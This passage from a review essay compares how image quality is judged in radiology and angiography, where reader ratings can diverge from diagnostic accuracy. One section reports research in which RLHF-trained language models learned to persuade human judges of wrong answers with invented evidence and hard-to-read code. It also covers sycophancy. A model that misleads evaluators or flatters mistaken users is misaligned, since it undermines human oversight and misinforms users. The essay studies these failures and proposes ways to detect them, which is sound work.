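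Eight experienced radiologists scored each patient from 0 to 100 for suspicion of significant cancer and rated the T2-weighted images from 1 to 4 on several aspects of quality. They read the images in three sessions, four weeks apart. They judged each patient first from the T2-weighted images alone, then again with diffusion images added. Diffusion images show how water moves through tissue, and the researchers had not accelerated them.

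| | Full scan | 3× faster | 6× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, T2-weighted alone | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| AUC, with diffusion images | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Sharpness | 2.85 | 3.03 | 2.94 |
| Noise (higher is better) | 2.78 | 2.90 | 2.88 |
| How clearly lesions stand out | 2.74 | 2.84 | 2.80 |
| Overall quality | 2.74 | 2.84 | 2.81 |

On average, the radiologists rated the faster images slightly higher on every aspect in the table, including how clearly lesions stood out. But their diagnoses from the T2-weighted images tended to get worse as the scans got faster, which ratings alone would not have shown.

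The drop in AUC was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and van Lohuizen and colleagues conclude that the faster scans preserved diagnostic performance, though they also note the downward trend. Their evidence can't support the claim of preserved performance, because they report no non-inferiority margin. They estimate the loss at sixfold speed as 0.04 (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.12), although the AUCs in their table differ by 0.06. With that interval, the sixfold scan would fail any margin below 0.12. The interval is wide partly because only 25 patients had significant cancer. The radiologists also agreed less at sixfold speed in all three groups of cases.

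The loss could also be smaller than it looks, because the right answers depended partly on the full scan. Of the 95 patients who counted as cancer-free, 71 had never had a finding on the full scan that warranted a biopsy. If a faster image had revealed a cancer that the full scan missed, the study would have recorded a false alarm. This probably happened rarely, since van Lohuizen and colleagues cite evidence that 90% to 97% of patients with such scans have no significant cancer. A larger study with a margin set in advance would settle the question better than further analysis of these 120 patients.

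### Studies that collect only ratings

Madoff, Tamez Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence-based image processing algorithm*, set their margins in advance but asked a different question. They studied angiography, in which doctors use X-ray images of blood vessels to guide instruments through the body. Thirteen physicians compared new denoising software with the previous version on 553 image series. Three of them saw each pair side by side, unlabelled and in random positions.

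For the new software to count as non-inferior, the confidence interval for the share of ratings in which readers judged it the same or better had to lie above 70%, and they could judge it much worse in fewer than 5%. They judged it the same or better in 98.9%. The researchers then tested 26 claims of superiority in a fixed order, with a rule to stop at the first failure. The first 22 passed. The 23rd concerned overall quality in digital subtraction angiography, which removes the background and leaves only the vessels. Readers rated the new software better in 52.3% of these cases, too few to show that the true share was above half. The researchers therefore stopped testing, although one of the three remaining claims would have passed.

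This is strong evidence that physicians prefer the new images, especially those from live X-ray video. But the physicians didn't have to find a narrowed vessel or locate a wire, so the study can't show whether they would make fewer mistakes with the new images. They reported more confidence in assessing vessels and devices in most kinds of image, but more confidence doesn't always mean more accuracy. Four of the 13 had helped to collect the images, and the software's manufacturer, Siemens Healthineers, employs some of the paper's authors. The physicians had also seen example images during an introduction to the technology, so some may have recognised the new software's images even without labels.

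In *Image-domain deep learning denoising for low-dose chest CT* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), two readers rated the images from 1 to 5 and preferred the denoised low-dose scans to the same scans without denoising. The researchers removed the labels and shuffled the images, but they warn that complete blinding "could not be fully guaranteed" because denoised images look distinctive. One of the two readers also made the study's measurements of noise and contrast.

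The denoised scans got ratings similar to those of standard-dose scans, which used about four times as much radiation. But the standard-dose scans came from different patients, and Yao and colleagues state that the lack of a significant difference is not evidence of equivalence and that they didn't test lesion detection. A hospital would need such a test before lowering the dose based on these ratings, given what happened with the prostate scans and with the denoising networks that improved PSNR while fading faint lesions.

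### When human approval is the target

Language models are the clearest example of how training can affect human judgement. If developers train a model on human preferences and people then judge it, human approval is both the training target and the evaluation score.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects the judges. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote programs. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct. They recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 student programmers to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Correct verdicts earned the judges more money.

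| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three experiments, so nearly all the extra approval was mistaken. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. The judges didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

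The trained model learned to argue better for wrong answers. Before training, it might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other, which gave the mistake away. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, and the quotations and statistics it invented were more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so the judges relied more on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. The reward in the programming experiment came from two simple tests meant to imitate the judges' habits, because the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model.

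When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so reinforcement learning itself was probably not the cause.

### Evidence from newer models

These models are small by current standards, and more recent research has focused on a narrower problem, sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. A comparison of 17 language models, summarised in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), found that alignment tuning increased sycophancy, while larger models and those trained to reason were less prone to it.

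*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases sycophancy if agreeable answers are over-represented among the original model's highest-reward answers. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to mistaken users endorse the mistake, but 50% of the highest-reward tenth do. Selecting from that tenth raises the rate to 50%. If only 20% of that tenth endorsed the mistake, the same selection would lower the rate to 20%.

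Whether approval encourages flattery therefore depends on what people reward. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. These results are evidence against the view that human preferences always encourage flattery, but they don't rule out harm when users are mistaken, because an average over all questions can hide a bias in a few of them.

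### Keeping the judges independent

Recruiting judges who supplied none of the training labels prevents a model from scoring well by learning the labellers' tastes, but it isn't enough to keep the score independent. People tend to be persuaded by the same things, so two groups of judges can share errors, just as two translation metrics can. In Wen's experiments, the trained models misled judges who had not supplied the training labels.

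Questions with known answers help more because they let the evaluator measure approval and correctness separately. The most useful figure is the share of wrong outputs that judges accept, compared before and after training. If that share rises, approval has become a less reliable score, even if average quality has improved. To test for sycophancy, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends asking the same question with the user taking opposite positions, varying the order of the options, and scoring agreement separately from correctness, so that a model that politely corrects a false belief should not lose marks for disagreeing.

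Judges also need enough time. The passages in Wen's first task averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The judges had three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of a passage, so they often had to rely on the model's argument. The reward in the first row of the table came from people who had worked without a time limit, but this didn't protect judges who had one. More time might have reduced the effect considerably, though Wen and colleagues didn't test this.

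They didn't compare judges of different ability either, so their results don't show how much expertise would help. An expert can catch errors that sound plausible to other people, but only by checking the claims rather than judging the presentation. For tasks without known answers, the evaluator can plant deliberate errors in some outputs and count how many the experts catch, though natural errors may be harder to spot. In a related test, a detector that worked almost perfectly on a model with deliberately trained faults did little better than chance on Wen's models.

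### When to use people and when to use a model observer

Human readings are slow. In *Patient Exposure Optimisation Through Task-Based Assessment*, three physicists each picked which of four images contained the signal, 100 times for each of 32 combinations of conditions, for a total of 9,600 decisions on one scanner and one family of artificial signals. Readers also disagree. In the angiography study, two physicians who rated the same pair of images gave identical ratings for overall quality only 49.3% of the time, although 94.7% of their ratings were within one step of each other.

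A model observer can score thousands of images at almost no cost and gives the same result every time. It is better than human readers for comparing hundreds of scanner settings, or for measuring how much information an image contains, whether or not people can use it. But consistent scores don't necessarily predict how well people will read the images. Disagreement between human readers can also be informative, because a hospital needs to know if a new scan helps some radiologists and confuses others.

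The usual compromise is to check the model observer against people on a sample of images and use it to score the rest. *Objective comparison of lesion detectability*, for example, used scores from two physicists and two radiologists on 240 nuclear-medicine images to validate a channelized Hotelling observer. But agreement with people on one kind of image processing may not hold for another.

*Correlation of Automated in Vivo Image Quality With Radiologist's Performance* (Zarei, Ria and colleagues, 2026) compared d′ with three radiologists' verdicts on 161 liver lesions. One set of CT images used a standard dose and conventional reconstruction, while the other used 65% less radiation and a neural network.

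| Lesion size | Radiologists' accuracy, conventional → network | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 mm | 48% → 35% | +34% |
| 6 to 10 mm | 92% → 78% | +29% |
| Over 10 mm | 96% → 96% | +31% |

The low-dose network images scored much better on d′, but the radiologists did worse with them on small and medium lesions. The lower dose may explain the radiologists' mistakes, but d′ came from the same images and should have reflected the lower dose too. Some of the disagreement may also come from a difference in tasks, because the radiologists judged whether lesions were malignant and d′ measures how detectable they are.

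Zarei and colleagues then adjusted the part of the formula that represents noise in human vision until d′ fell for the network images, as the radiologists' accuracy had for the smaller lesions. They fitted the adjustment to the same readings they used to show the improved match, so the match isn't independent evidence that the new formula works. No single setting fitted both kinds of image, and the final version uses a different one for each. An evaluator with a third kind of reconstruction would therefore need new readings before trusting the formula.

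It is often worth using both kinds of judge on the same images. Gallas defines a reader's efficiency as

efficiency = (d′ of the reader / d′ of the ideal observer)²

If the ideal observer has a d′ of 2 and a radiologist has an AUC of 0.76, which corresponds to a d′ of 1, the radiologist's efficiency is 25%. If a new method lowers this efficiency but not the ideal observer's d′, more training or a different display might help the radiologist use the information still in the image.

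Human readers should make the final judgement when people will use the output, particularly if the method is new or developers have optimised it for a model observer. Readings are expensive, so it makes sense to screen the candidates with a model observer first and give readers only the best few, along with the old method for comparison. If the developers then change the method in response to the readers' judgements, the next comparison needs different readers and new cases.
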